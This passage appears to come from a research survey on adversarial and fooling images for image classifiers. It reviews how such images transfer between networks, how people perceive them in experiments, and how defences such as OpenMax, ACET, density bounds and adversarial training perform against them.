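If both kinds of image exploited the same shared features, we might expect them to transfer about equally well. Reported transfer rates for unrecognisable images range from almost zero to more than 80%.

In 2014, Nguyen and colleagues evolved CPPN images against one ImageNet network and tested them on another. Two networks of the same design, differing only in their random starting weights, gave the same top label to 62.8% of the images in one direction and 65.9% in the other. Between different designs, agreement dropped to 20.7% for images evolved against GoogLeNet and tested on AlexNet, and 17.3% the other way. Chance agreement among 1,000 classes would be about 0.1%, so even these lower figures show substantial transfer. But high confidence rarely transferred, even between networks of the same design, which both gave at least 99% confidence to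 only 5.0% of the images in one direction and 7.2% in the other.

The inverted attack transferred much less on ImageNet. In Nie and colleagues' tests, no second network kept the correct label for more than 3.8% of the images. Borji confirmed the drop with different networks but found much better transfer on simpler datasets. On MNIST, the second network kept 95% to 98% of the labels. On CIFAR-10, a VGG-11 kept 50% of the labels for images made against a ResNet-18, and the ResNet-18 kept 23% in the other direction. Borji concludes that transfer falls as the task becomes more complex, but the number of classes, the networks and the distances also differ between these tests.

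A gradient attack from 2023, built for transfer, did far better. It starts from a blank or noisy image and changes each pixel value by at most 32 on a scale of 0 to 255. It borrows three techniques from small-perturbation attacks to help the image fool other networks. It averages gradients over many steps, randomly resizes and pads the image before computing each gradient, and blurs the gradient so that neighbouring pixels change together.

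| Images | Made against | Tested on | Intended label given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolved CPPN patterns (Nguyen and colleagues) | GoogLeNet | AlexNet | 20.7% |
| Inverted attack (Nie and colleagues) | Four networks | The other three | 0–3.8% |
| Inverted attack, minimum distance 30 (Borji) | ResNet-152 | VGG-16 | 10–12.5% |
| Inverted attack, minimum distance 100 (Borji) | ResNet-152 | VGG-16 | 0% |
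| Plain gradient ascent from black | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | 17.0% |
| Transfer attack of 2023, from black | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | 50.7% |
| Transfer attack of 2023, from uniform noise | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | 1.8% |
| Transfer attack of 2023, from black | Inception v3 | VGG-16 | 2.5% |

(For the CPPN images, the figure is the share with the same top label on both networks. Borji gives both 10% and 12.5% for the same inverted test.)

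Several differences in method could explain the conflict, and the 2023 experiments varied some of them. The techniques added to improve transfer had the clearest effect, tripling the success rate when the starting image was black. Nie and colleagues used momentum too, but not resizing or blurring. An image that has to keep its label after random resizing can't depend on exact pixel positions, and blurring produces smoother patterns. CPPN patterns are also smooth, which may be why they transferred fairly well without any special effort.

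The starting image matters just as much. When the attacker optimised images against three networks at once and tested them on a fourth, 64.8% of those that started from black transferred, compared with only 8.2% of those that started from uniform noise. Gupta and colleagues similarly found that their specks fooled encoders on a plain canvas but not on a noisy one. The inverted attack starts from a photograph, which is also a busy background.

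The choice of networks probably partly explains the low transfer that Nie and colleagues found. Three of their four networks were Inception designs, so every pair they tested included at least one. The 2023 attack also failed with Inception networks, and the images it made against Inception v3 worked on other networks at most 4.5% of the time. But Borji's inverted images failed to transfer from a ResNet to a VGG, so Inception can't be the whole explanation.

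"Transfer" also means something different for the inverted attack, because a second network can keep the original label by recognising what is still visible of the object. Borji's VGG-16 kept 81% of the labels at the smallest distance, where much of the object was still visible. At a minimum distance of 30, it recognised 12.5% of the attacked images and 15.5% of the matched noise controls, so the attack had added nothing that the VGG-16 could use. On CIFAR-10, some of the attack's effect seems to have transferred, since VGG-11 did much better on attacked images than on noise.

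The 2023 attack also fooled Google's commercial image-recognition service with 63.4% of the images made from black, compared with 0.2% of those made from uniform noise. But the test was lenient, because the service could return up to ten labels and a label similar in meaning counted as a success, even "animal" for a shark. The study included no test with people, and a pattern of up to 32 steps on black could contain faint shapes that would show if the picture were brightened.

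Comparing these figures with those for small perturbations is harder still. Szegedy and colleagues reported transfer rates between 6.6% and 47% on MNIST, but they counted any wrong label on the second network. A fooling image has to receive one particular label, which is a much stricter requirement on ImageNet. The closest comparison is Goodfellow and colleagues' measurement of how often two classifiers agreed on the wrong digit (up to 84.6%), but it leaves out images that fooled only one of them. A fair comparison would require attacking the same networks with the same transfer techniques and fixing the target label in advance for both kinds of image.

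## What do people see in these images?

"Unrecognisable" and "imperceptible" are claims about people, but most papers on attacks assume them without testing anyone. Nguyen and colleagues judged their fooling images by eye, and Borji's pilot had only five volunteers. Larger experiments suggest that people can often guess from a short list which label a network gave a fooling image, though they rarely seem to recognise the object. Perturbations of a few brightness steps influence people, but far less than they influence networks.

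### Guessing the network's label

In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) told participants about a machine that names objects in pictures and sometimes gives surprising answers. The participants then saw images that had produced such answers and guessed the machine's answer. Zhou and Firestone ran eight experiments, recruiting 200 people online for each of seven and 400 for the other.

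The first experiment used 48 of the CPPN images that Nguyen and colleagues had evolved against AlexNet. Each image appeared with AlexNet's label and a random label from the other 47 images. People chose AlexNet's label 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and preferred it for 45 of the 48 images.

A random label can be easy to reject. If people must choose between "bagel" and "pinwheel" for a golden blob, they can pick "bagel" by colour alone. Zhou and Firestone therefore ran a second experiment in which the alternative was AlexNet's own second choice, such as "pretzel" for the blob. In two further experiments, people chose from all 48 labels. In one of these, the researchers left out the story about the machine and just asked "What is this?"

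Zhou and Firestone mostly report the percentage of participants who agreed with the network more often than chance, which was 88% when there were 48 labels. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, object that this figure doesn't show how often each person agreed. Someone who guesses randomly on 48 images with 48 labels will match the network once on average, so two matches were enough to count as above chance. Half of the people with exactly one match also counted. By this method, 45% of people guessing at random would count as above chance.

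Dujmović and colleagues used the same data to calculate the average share of images on which people and network agreed:

| Images | Answer options | People analysed | People above chance | Average agreement | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPPN | Network's label or a random one | 185 | 98% | 74% | 50% |
| CPPN | Network's first or second choice | 181 | 91% | 62% | 50% |
| CPPN | 48 labels, guess the machine's answer | 161 | 88% | 10% | 2% |
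| CPPN | 48 labels, "What is this?" | 174 | 90% | 10% | 2% |
| Evolved static | Eight static images for one label | 167 | 81% | 29% | 12.5% |
| Perturbed digits | The nine other digits | 164 | 89% | 16% | 11% |
| Photographs with a noisy patch in one corner | Network's label or a random one | 195 | 87% | 73% | 50% |
| 3D objects with an altered texture | Network's label or a random one | 368 | 83% | 60% | 50% |

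With 48 labels to choose from, the average participant picked the same label as the network for about five images. That is five times the number expected from guessing, so the agreement is real, but none of the 335 people in those two experiments agreed with the network on as many as half of the images.

A few images accounted for much of the agreement. The chain-link fence was the only image for which a majority chose the network's label, and Dujmović and colleagues say it simply depicts a fence. For about three quarters of the images, the most popular answer was not the network's label. Zhou and Firestone stress that the network's label was among the five most popular answers for 63% of the images, compared with 10.4% expected by chance. People's answers clustered around labels that suited the picture, and the network's label was often one of them.

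### Recognising an object or ruling out a label

Picking a label from a short list is much easier than recognising an object unprompted, because a person can rule out the alternatives. Suppose the colours and curves in a picture fit ten of the 48 labels, including the one the network chose, and a person picks randomly among those ten. With all 48 labels to choose from, the person matches the network 10% of the time. With only the network's label and a random alternative, the person matches it about 90% of the time without recognising anything, because the alternative usually doesn't fit the picture.

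People chose the network's label 74% of the time when given two options, but only 10% of the time when given 48. If they had either recognised the labelled object or guessed blindly, these figures would mean that they recognised it 48% of the time in the first experiment and 8% in the second. Both experiments used the same pictures, so recognition followed by blind guessing can't explain both results. People must have had partial information, which was often enough to rule out one random label but rarely enough to rule out 47.

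Zhou and Firestone accept that their participants probably didn't truly recognise most of the images. They distinguish between looking like something and looking to *be* that thing. A cloud can look like a dog, for example, without anyone taking it for one. An image classifier can't make this distinction because it has to pick a label from its list. On this view, a fair comparison gives people a list too, and the network's answer of "bagel" may mean only that no other label fits better.

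This argument explains the classifier's label better than its confidence. Zhou and Firestone suggest that a softmax over participants' votes could also produce high confidence, but the result depends on whether the softmax uses vote counts or vote shares. In the static experiment, the correct image got about 48 of 167 votes on average. If the other seven images got 17 each, softmax would give the correct image almost 100% using counts but 15% using shares.

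Neither paper reports how often people name the same object as the network without a list of labels to choose from. Even the "What is this?" experiment gave people 48 labels. Dujmović and colleagues asked 20 people to write three labels of their own for each of 20 fooling images, but they used the answers to design another experiment and don't report how many matched the networks' labels. The literal claim that people can't recognise these images is plausible for most of them, but these experiments don't test it directly.

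### Different options, different images

Dujmović and colleagues then ran five experiments of their own, each with about 200 people. The first used ten of the CPPN images, each shown with the network's label and three alternatives. People chose the network's label 49.8% of the time when the alternatives were random. This fell to 28.5%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, when the alternatives named objects that shared visible features with the image. One image, for instance, contained a fluorescent orange curve. The network labelled it "volcano", and the similar-looking alternatives were "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp".

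The researchers chose these alternatives using their own judgement, to make the test hard. But the network had the same alternatives available and still gave its own label over 99% confidence, and people would easily choose "volcano" over "table lamp" for a clear photograph of a volcano. The low agreement therefore shows that the picture lacks what people need to identify the object. People may still see some connection between the picture and the label, since with random alternatives their agreement was almost twice the level expected from guessing.

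The choice of image mattered as much as the choice of labels. Nguyen and colleagues evolved five images for each class, and Dujmović and colleagues asked 100 people which of the five looked most and least like a member of the class. New participants then saw either the ten best or the ten worst images, with random alternative labels. Their agreement with the network was well above chance for the best images and below chance for the worst, even though the network was equally confident about both sets. People therefore tended to avoid the network's label for the worst images, presumably because another label suited the picture better.

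Agreement was even lower for images that had fooled MNIST networks. When people chose from ten digits, it was only slightly above chance for the CPPN images and at chance for static. For the ImageNet images in the same experiment, agreement was about 26%, compared with 10% for guessing.

Zhou and Firestone found 29% agreement for ImageNet static, more than twice the chance rate. Dujmović and colleagues tested static made differently, by starting from random pixels and following the gradient until AlexNet or ResNet-18 assigned the target class more than 99% confidence. People saw three of these images and five photographs of the target class, and had to pick the static image that matched the photographs. They did no better than chance, and no image scored significantly above it.

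The evolved static may contain more for people to see. Zhou and Firestone mention that a very close look can reveal a small object, often near the centre. Their participants also saw the same eight images on every trial and improved with practice. Static images are therefore too varied for a general claim about recognition, and the result for one attack may not hold for another.

If people and networks used the same features, people should agree most with labels that many networks share. Dujmović and colleagues tested this with 20 evolved images that at least nine of ten networks had labelled the same way. Agreement was again well above chance when the alternative labels were random, but slightly below chance when the alternatives were based on labels that the 20 people had written. The set was deliberately hard, because the researchers had removed images that looked like the target class.

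The result also bears on Zhou and Firestone's conjecture that people will tend to say an attack's images resemble the target class if its changes are visible, transfer between networks and survive transformations of the image. The 20 images transferred well and were plainly visible, though Dujmović and colleagues don't report whether they survived transformations. People saw enough resemblance to prefer the networks' label to a random one, but not to the labels they would have used themselves.

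### Noticing a change

Whether people notice a small perturbation is a separate question from whether it influences what they see. An "imperceptible" change is one they don't notice, and sometimes the display guarantees this. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) point out in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* that the change to the famous panda photograph is too small for an ordinary 8-bit image file to store. Nobody could therefore see it on a normal screen.

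At larger budgets, a test is needed to find out whether people notice the changes. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) describes a test in which 330 participants judged whether images had been altered, at budgets of 1, 2, 4 and 8 brightness steps. They first saw examples of altered and unaltered images, so they knew what to look for. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard* (2025), a study of brain responses, used a small pilot test to check that its smallest perturbations were below the detection threshold.

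Most of the perturbed images Zhou and Firestone used had visible changes. Some digits had up to 14% of their pixels altered, and the photographs had a noisy patch that sometimes looked like a miniature version of the target object. Zhou and Firestone doubt that anyone could see a gibbon in the panda photograph, but suggest that the limits of the eye could explain this, rather than a difference in how people and networks recognise objects.

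Dujmović and colleagues reply that the limits of human eyesight can't be the main explanation for adversarial images in general. The same evolutionary algorithm produced some images on which people agreed with the network and others on which they didn't, and there is no reason to think only the second group relied on details too fine to see. Some other attacks change an object's colour or pose, which anyone can see. The researchers think networks often rely on features that people see but ignore.

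### A glimpse of a perturbed photograph

Elsayed and colleagues tested whether perturbations that fool networks also influence people who see an image only briefly. They showed 38 people photographs for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by flickering random patterns that interrupt further processing. Participants then chose between two classes, such as cat and dog. People who see a photograph this briefly make mistakes even when it is unaltered, so a small effect of the perturbation can show up in the error rate.

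The researchers couldn't compute gradients for a human brain, so they optimised each perturbation to fool ten networks at once and relied on it transferring to people. They also added a layer to the networks that blurred the image towards its edges, as the eye does. Each perturbation could change a pixel's brightness by at most 32 of the 255 steps. A change of that size is easy to notice, but someone with time to look would still recognise the original object.

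The control images used the same perturbation, turned upside down before it was added to the photograph. Flipping keeps the perturbation's size and texture but breaks its alignment with the image. On two networks that were not used to make the images, the normal perturbations produced the intended wrong class 57% to 89% of the time, and the flipped ones at most 1.5% of the time.

People made more mistakes with the normal perturbations than with the flipped ones. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports the same experiment with effect sizes. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in error rates was 4 to 9 percentage points. Cohen's d, the average difference divided by the typical spread between results, was 0.66, a moderate effect.

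The perturbation might have covered an important part of the object that a flipped copy of it would miss. Elsayed and colleagues addressed this with photographs that belonged to neither of the two classes people could choose between. For example, they perturbed a photograph of an aeroplane towards "dog" and asked whether it showed a cat or a dog. People chose the target class more often than chance for all three pairs of classes. Covering part of an aeroplane wouldn't make it look more like a dog than a cat, so the perturbations must have carried some information about the target.

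This bias was significant when people answered quickly but not when they answered slowly. Elsayed and colleagues conclude that their images fool people only under time pressure. In a later version without a time limit, a small effect seemed to remain, with error rates of 13.5% for the normal perturbations and 8.9% for the flipped ones. Veerabadran and colleagues acknowledge that hidden details could explain some of that difference.

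A brain-imaging study found no effect on people's answers, but its task was poorly suited to finding one. In *Representation of white- and black-box adversarial examples in deep neural networks* (Han, Yoon and colleagues, 2019), 14 people viewed 48 images for 300 milliseconds each and pressed a button when two in a row were both animate or both inanimate. Average accuracy was between 96.6% and 99.2% whether or not the images were perturbed, which left little room for a difference. The target class was always "gibbon", and half of the images were faces of people or animals. Someone who saw a gibbon in one of those would still have classed it as animate.

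The brain scans are also inconclusive. Brain responses to images with computed perturbations showed a significant similarity to the network's responses to clean images, but brain responses to the clean images did not. The measurements were noisy and came from few people, so they don't establish how the brain handles adversarial perturbations.

### Small biases without time pressure

Veerabadran and colleagues removed the time limit and used smaller budgets of 2, 4, 8 and 16 brightness steps. People saw two altered versions of the same photograph side by side and chose the one that looked more like a given class. Both versions showed the same object, so it couldn't favour either answer. There were three main experiments with almost 400 people in each:

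- Both versions showed an object of the class in question, such as a cat. One perturbation raised the networks' confidence in "cat" and the other lowered it.
- The photograph showed something else. One version had a perturbation towards "cat", and the other had a mirror image of that perturbation.
- The photograph again showed something else, but one perturbation aimed at "cat" and the other at "truck". People sometimes had to choose the more cat-like version and sometimes the more truck-like one.

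The last design is the most convincing. In the first, a perturbation could make a cat look more cat-like just by sharpening the picture, and in the second, people could choose whichever version looked more distorted. Neither effect would lead people to give different answers to different questions about the same two pictures.

People favoured the networks' choice in all three experiments. Averaged over the four budgets, they picked it 3 to 5 percentage points more often than chance in the first experiment and 5 to 7 points more often in the other two. The bias grew with the budget but was still detectable at two brightness steps, with a Cohen's d of about 0.2. At that budget in the cat-and-truck design, people chose the expected picture 52% of the time, while a network not used to make the perturbations chose it 85.3% of the time.

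A bias of two points is too small to detect in one person's answers, because someone who guessed on all 96 test questions would typically be about five points above or below 50% by chance. The effect appears only in the average over many people, most of whom would presumably name the object correctly. In a separate test, participants made relatively few errors when they classified single images, even at a budget of 16.

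The perturbations were also not minimal. Veerabadran and colleagues optimised them to fool several networks and to survive rotation, resizing and shifting. This probably favours broader patterns than an attack on one network would produce. Even a budget of two steps is about 25 times the typical change per pixel value that the Boundary Attack needed to fool a ResNet-50. These experiments therefore don't show that the smallest label-changing perturbations influence people.

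These results show that some perturbations contain features that both people and networks associate with a class, which is consistent with the theory of non-robust features. In a direct comparison at a perturbation budget of 16, people preferred perturbations made with vision transformers to those made with convolutional networks 10 to 13 percentage points more often than chance. The transformers' perturbations contained more edges, and people tended to prefer the picture whose perturbation had more edges, although the correlation was weak (0.16).

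## Which defences stop which attack?

A defence against small perturbations has to make the classifier label the perturbed photograph correctly. A fooling image has no correct label, so the best a classifier can do is reject it or give every class a low confidence. Most defences are designed for only one of these outcomes, and success against one kind of image is often weak evidence of success against the other.

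### A class for fooling images

One simple defence is to train the network on fooling images as a class of their own. Nguyen and colleagues tried this with their CPPN images:

1. Train a network on the ordinary images.
2. Evolve fooling images against it.
3. Add these images to the training set as an extra class, and train a new network on the larger set.
4. Evolve fooling images against the new network, and repeat.

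"Deep Neural Networks Are Easily Fooled" describes fifteen networks trained in sequence on MNIST, the first on the original digits alone and the later ones with fooling images added. By the last network, almost a quarter of the training images were fooling images. The networks learned to reject the old fooling images, but evolution kept finding new ones. The median confidence for newly evolved images was 99.99% on the first network and 99.15% on the last. It dropped to 72.52% on the fourth network and 76.13% on the seventh, but was above 97% again on the fifth and eighth.

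A single round of retraining on ImageNet worked much better, reducing the median confidence of newly evolved CPPN images from 88.1% to 11.7% with no loss of accuracy on photographs. The extra class contained 9,000 training images, about seven times as many as an ordinary class. Nguyen and colleagues write that retraining didn't prevent fooling without this imbalance. They suspect that CPPN images are easier to tell apart from photographs than from handwritten digits.

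Nguyen and colleagues also showed the retrained network 70 recognisable pictures from Picbreeder, the website where visitors had selected CPPN images, and it put 45 of them in the fooling class. The network had apparently learned to detect the style of CPPN images, whether or not they showed an object, so there is no reason to expect it to detect static. They report no attack on the retrained network with static or gradient ascent, and no second round on ImageNet.

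Gupta and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2025 with three attacks on three ImageNet networks, using 10,000 fooling images to train the extra class. The table gives the median confidence before and after retraining.

| Attack | AlexNet | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPPN, 2014 settings | 90.81% → 83.97% | 51.62% → 60.05% | 79.48% → 75.42% |
| Direct encoding, extended | 99.91% → 99.72% | 79.51% → 2.60% | 99.49% → 99.95% |
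| SPOOF | 96.85% → 97.24% | 98.02% → 99.72% | 99.61% → 99.99% |

The only large drop was for static on ResNet-50, where the attack still succeeded for 35.4% of the target classes. SPOOF's scores rose, but it had 150,000 queries per class after retraining and only 50,000 before. The higher scores therefore show that an attacker with three times as many queries can overcome whatever protection retraining gave, not that retraining made the networks easier to fool.

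AlexNet's drop on CPPN images, from 90.81% to 83.97%, is much smaller than the drop to 11.7% in 2014. The most likely explanation is the amount of retraining. Nguyen and colleagues trained a new network for 450,000 steps, while Gupta and colleagues adjusted only the final layer. A final layer can only reweight features that the network already computes, so it can't learn a new detector for the style of the images. Gupta and colleagues conclude that retraining offers "no meaningful resilience", but their experiment supports this only for retraining the final layer.

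### Low confidence far from the data

An extra class protects against images that resemble the examples used to train it. A more general approach is to make the classifier unsure about anything far from the ordinary training images. Goodfellow and colleagues' radial basis function (RBF) network does this by design, and it made no confident errors when they tested it on Gaussian noise.

Hein and colleagues prove why. In their version, each logit is a sum of bell-shaped bumps centred on the training images xₗ:

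fₖ(x) = Σₗ αₖₗ exp(−γ‖x − xₗ‖²)

Far from every training image, all the bumps shrink towards zero, so the logits tie and softmax gives each of the K classes a confidence of about 1/K. Let r be the distance to the nearest training image, and α the largest total difference between the weights of two classes. Every confidence is then within ε of 1/K if

r² ≥ (1/γ) · ln( α / ln(1 + Kε) )

With ten classes, γ = 1 and α = 20, a distance of 2.4 is enough to keep every confidence between 9% and 11%. A search that starts from static therefore has to move close to a training image to reach high confidence. But Goodfellow and colleagues didn't run such a search on their RBF network.

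An RBF network gives less protection against small perturbations. It still mislabels many altered digits, but with so little confidence that a system could discard those answers. Its main drawback is lower accuracy on ordinary images, because each RBF unit responds only to inputs near one point, and a shifted or rotated image may be far from it. When Goodfellow and colleagues tried to build deep networks from these units, every model that resisted perturbations also had a high error rate on its own training set.

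### A threshold on confidence

With an ordinary network, a designer can reject any image whose confidence (the highest softmax probability) is below a threshold. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, measured how well this works without fixing a threshold. Their measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen ordinary image gets a higher confidence than a randomly chosen abnormal one. Guessing gives 50%, and a value near zero means the abnormal images almost always get the higher confidence.

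For Gaussian noise, the AUROC was 97% on CIFAR-10, 90% on MNIST and 88% on CIFAR-100. The method worked fairly well on MNIST even though the network's average confidence in the noise was 91%, because most correctly labelled digits received an even higher confidence. Results vary between networks, and in one experiment in *Detecting Adversarial Examples and Other Misclassifications in Neural Networks by Introspection* (2019), the same method let through all of the Gaussian noise.

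A confidence threshold fails when an attacker optimises the noise to raise the network's confidence. On CIFAR-10, it detected the smoothed noise of Hein and colleagues with an AUROC of 83%, but only 3.5% after they optimised the noise. A threshold high enough to reject the optimised noise would also have rejected nearly all the real photographs. The CPPN images of 2014 had already shown the same problem on AlexNet.

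How well a confidence threshold detects small perturbations depends on when the attack stops. DeepFool stops just across the decision boundary, where the two highest logits are almost equal, so neither class can have much more than half of the probability. In the 2019 introspection paper, the average confidence was 54.0% for DeepFool's images and 94.8% for correctly classified ones. The threshold was the best of the three detectors compared on DeepFool's CIFAR-10 images. The many-step gradient sign method keeps increasing the loss after the label has changed, and the threshold's AUROC against it was 14.4%.

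### OpenMax

OpenMax looks at the whole pattern of logits rather than just the highest probability. A photograph of a hammerhead shark usually raises the logits for other sharks and large fish too. A search for a fooling image raises the "hammerhead" logit, or lowers the others, without reproducing this pattern. Bendale and Boult (2015), in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, use the difference to add an "unknown" class without retraining the network:

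1. For each class, average the logits of the training images that the network labels correctly.
2. Measure how far these images are from their class average, and fit a probability curve to the largest distances. The curve gives the probability that an image at a given distance is an outlier.
3. For a new image, reduce each of the ten highest logits according to its outlier probability, with smaller reductions for lower-ranked classes.
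4. Add up the amounts removed, use the total as the logit for "unknown", and apply softmax to all 1,001 logits.
5. Reject the image if "unknown" has the highest probability, or if the highest probability is below a threshold.

Suppose an image has logits of 10 for "baseball", 4 for "starfish" and 2 for "remote control". Ordinary softmax gives "baseball" a probability of 99.7%. If the image is so far from the baseball average that OpenMax removes 80% of that logit, the "baseball" logit falls to 2 and the 8 removed goes to "unknown". The probability of "unknown" is then about 98%, and OpenMax rejects the image.

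Bendale and Boult tested OpenMax on AlexNet with 50,000 ordinary photographs, 15,000 photographs of unfamiliar objects and 15,000 of the fooling images from 2014. OpenMax handled 3,450 more of the 80,000 images correctly than softmax with the best threshold, and 9,847 more than the network without any rejection. The gain is modest, and the totals combine all three types of image, so they don't show how much OpenMax helped with fooling images alone. The attack that produced the fooling images was also not designed to defeat OpenMax.

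Bendale and Boult left small perturbations out of the experiment because the result would depend on which pairs of classes they chose. OpenMax rejected an image of a hammerhead altered so that the network would classify it as a scuba diver, since the two classes have very different logit patterns. But they expected OpenMax to miss a hammerhead altered to be classified as a great white shark. They hoped that any image that reproduced the full logit pattern for a class would also look like that class to people.

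A later experiment by Rozsa, Günther and Boult (2017), in *Adversarial Robustness*, went against that hope. Their attack chooses a list of logits t and changes the pixels to minimise

½ ‖t − Z(x)‖²

An ordinary version of the attack sets t to 100 for the target class and −100 for all the others. The version aimed at OpenMax sets t to the class average that OpenMax itself uses. Rozsa and colleagues attacked GoogLeNet from twelve starting images and tried to reach every other class from each. OpenMax initially classed all four unrecognisable images as unknown. The table gives the range of success rates across the starting images.

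| Starting images | Softmax, ordinary target | OpenMax, ordinary target | OpenMax, class-average target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight photographs | 99.3–100% | 64.5–91.0% | 97.2–100% |
| Two CPPN images | 99.6–99.9% | 72.9–81.8% | 94.7–98.2% |
| Two images of random noise | 99.0–99.9% | 75.3–79.3% | 95.1–95.6% |

OpenMax therefore made the ordinary attack harder but did little to stop an attacker who knew how it worked. The altered noise still looked like noise, with an average similarity to the original of 0.999, where 1 is identical, so an image could match the pattern of logits without showing a recognisable object.

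Rozsa and colleagues counted an attack as successful as soon as the target class had the highest probability, without applying OpenMax's final threshold. In their twelve examples with "goldfish" as the target, the confidence was between 6% and 37%. A threshold of 40% would have rejected all twelve, but also the original photographs of a bee and a marmot, which OpenMax labelled correctly with confidences of 15.5% and 39.3%. The attack could probably have reached higher confidence if it hadn't stopped at the first success.

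### Training on optimised noise

Hein and colleagues change the training, rather than adding a detector, so that the network itself gives low confidence on noise. Each training batch is half ordinary labelled images and half noise images. They make the noise images by generating random pixels or shuffling the pixels of training images, then blurring the result and restoring its contrast. Training lowers the network's highest confidence on the noise images.

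They tried two versions. One, called CEDA, uses the noise images as they are. The other, ACET, first searches near each noise image z for the point where the network is most confident, and lowers the confidence there:

minimise average loss on ordinary images + λ · average of max { log-confidence at u : ‖u − z‖∞ ≤ 0.3 }

A classifier's highest confidence can't fall below 10% with ten classes, or below 1% with the 100 classes of CIFAR-100. Both versions reached these minimums on plain noise. The next table gives the average confidence on noise that an attacker had optimised within the same distance of 0.3, using 200 steps instead of the 40 used in training.

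| Training data | Ordinary training | CEDA | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100% | 10.2% | 16.2% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 100% | 94.6% | 10.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 100% | 98.5% | 11.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100% | 98.5% | 1.3% |

Training on plain noise failed against optimised noise on three of the four datasets, as it had for Goodfellow and colleagues. ACET worked on all four and barely changed the error rate on ordinary test images.

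ACET protects much less well against images that differ from the noise it was trained on. In the earlier test with brightened and clipped noise, the SVHN network with ACET still gave more than 95% confidence to 50.2% of the images, though the CIFAR-10 network did so for only 3.4%. SPOOF's nearly black images would be another useful test, because most of their pixels differ by more than 0.3 from those of a typical grey noise image.

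ACET also lowered the networks' confidence on photographs with small perturbations, although training had included none. On CIFAR-10 the average confidence fell from 100% to 63.3%, but the AUROC was 51.2%, so a confidence threshold could separate these images from ordinary photographs barely better than guessing. On SVHN the AUROC was higher, at 77.8%. Hein and colleagues don't report how many perturbed images kept the correct label, so we can't tell whether ACET improved robust accuracy.

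### A guarantee around noise

A failed search for confident noise doesn't prove that there is none. Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know*, provide a proof for certain regions by combining an ordinary classifier with two simple models of how common an image is. One model estimates the density p(x|in) of images from the task, such as digits. The other estimates the density p(x|out) of images in general, using a large collection of small pictures. With M classes and equal weight on the two sources, the final confidence in class y is

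p(y|x) = [ p(y|x, in) · p(x|in) + p(x|out)/M ] / [ p(x|in) + p(x|out) ]

Here p(y|x, in) is the classifier's usual softmax output. Suppose it gives 99.9% to one of ten digits for an image whose density is 100 times as high under the general model as under the digit model. The final confidence is (0.999 × 0.01 + 0.1)/1.01, or 10.9%. If the density were instead 100 times as high under the digit model, the confidence would be 99%.

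Each density is a sum of bell-shaped bumps, much like the logits of an RBF network. If every bump in the general model is wider than every bump in the task model, the task density falls off faster, so the confidence must approach 1/M far from the training data. This holds even if the classifier is a ReLU network whose own confidence approaches 100% there.

The same construction gives a limit for a whole region of images. For every image within a distance R of a noise image, Meinke and Hein calculate a value b, which is an upper limit on the task density in that region divided by a lower limit on the general density. Nowhere in the region can the confidence exceed

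(1/M) · (1 + Mb)/(1 + b)

With ten classes and b = 0.011, the limit on confidence is about 11%. Calculating b requires only the distances from the noise image to the centres of the bumps, so there is no need to search the region or analyse the neural network. The tests then searched for high confidence in regions where the model with this limit couldn't exceed 1.1/M. Every other detection method tested failed on at least one dataset, even though the search started from uniform noise.

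The guarantee covers only these regions, so the task model could still give a high density to an unrecognisable image elsewhere. Plain Euclidean distance compares images poorly, so Meinke and Hein use a distance formula adapted to the training images. R is therefore not an ordinary L2 budget.

This defence can't correct the label of a perturbed photograph. The formula moves all the class probabilities towards 1/M without changing their order, so the predicted label is always the one the original classifier gave. It probably can't flag most small perturbations either, because the perturbed photograph stays close to ordinary images and its density hardly changes.

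### Classifying with a generative model

In the method of Meinke and Hein, the densities adjust only the confidence. A generative classifier uses them to choose the label as well. It has a model of p(x|y), the density of images within each class, and applies Bayes' rule. If all classes are equally common,

p(y|x) = p(x|y) / Σₖ p(x|k)

Schott and colleagues (2018) built such a classifier for MNIST, with a separate generative model for each digit. A diffusion classifier works similarly, using an image generator trained to remove noise. It adds noise to the picture, runs the generator once with each possible label, and chooses the label that gives the smallest error.

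A generative classifier can be confident about an image of static even though static is unlikely under every class, because Bayes' rule compares the classes only with one another. Suppose the image's log-density is −5,000 under the model for "3" and −5,010 under each of the other nine. The classifier's confidence in "3" is then 99.96%, even if a real 3 has a log-density of −100. To reject the static, the system also has to check whether the density itself is unusual. The earlier results on house numbers showed that even this check can fail when unfamiliar images get a normal or unusually high density.

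Using a generative model doesn't guarantee resistance to small perturbations. Goodfellow and colleagues tested one, and the fast gradient sign method fooled it on almost every digit. They chose this model because they could compute gradients through all of it, so the failure couldn't come from an ordinary classifier attached to it. They left open whether a different form of generative training would help.

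A generative classifier that resists small perturbations can still mislabel an image that has been altered to show a different object. Tramèr and colleagues turned one digit into another to attack defences including Binary-ABS, a version of the generative model by Schott and colleagues. Binary-ABS agreed with people on the altered digits far less often than an undefended network did.

### Adversarial training

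Adversarial training deals with small perturbations directly, by including them in the training objective:

minimise over θ: the average, over training images x with labels y, of max { J(θ, x + δ, y) : ‖δ‖ ≤ ε }

The inner part is a norm-bounded attack, which searches for the perturbation δ that most increases the loss J. The outer part adjusts the weights θ to reduce the loss on the attacked image. Because the weights keep changing, the attack has to run again at every training step. ACET has the same structure, but it searches near noise for high confidence instead of searching near photographs for wrong labels, as adversarial training does.

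For a two-class linear classifier, the worst perturbation can be calculated exactly. Within an L∞ limit of ε, it lowers the margin by ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. Adversarial training subtracts this amount from the margin of every training image, which discourages the classifier from spreading many weights over faint patterns.

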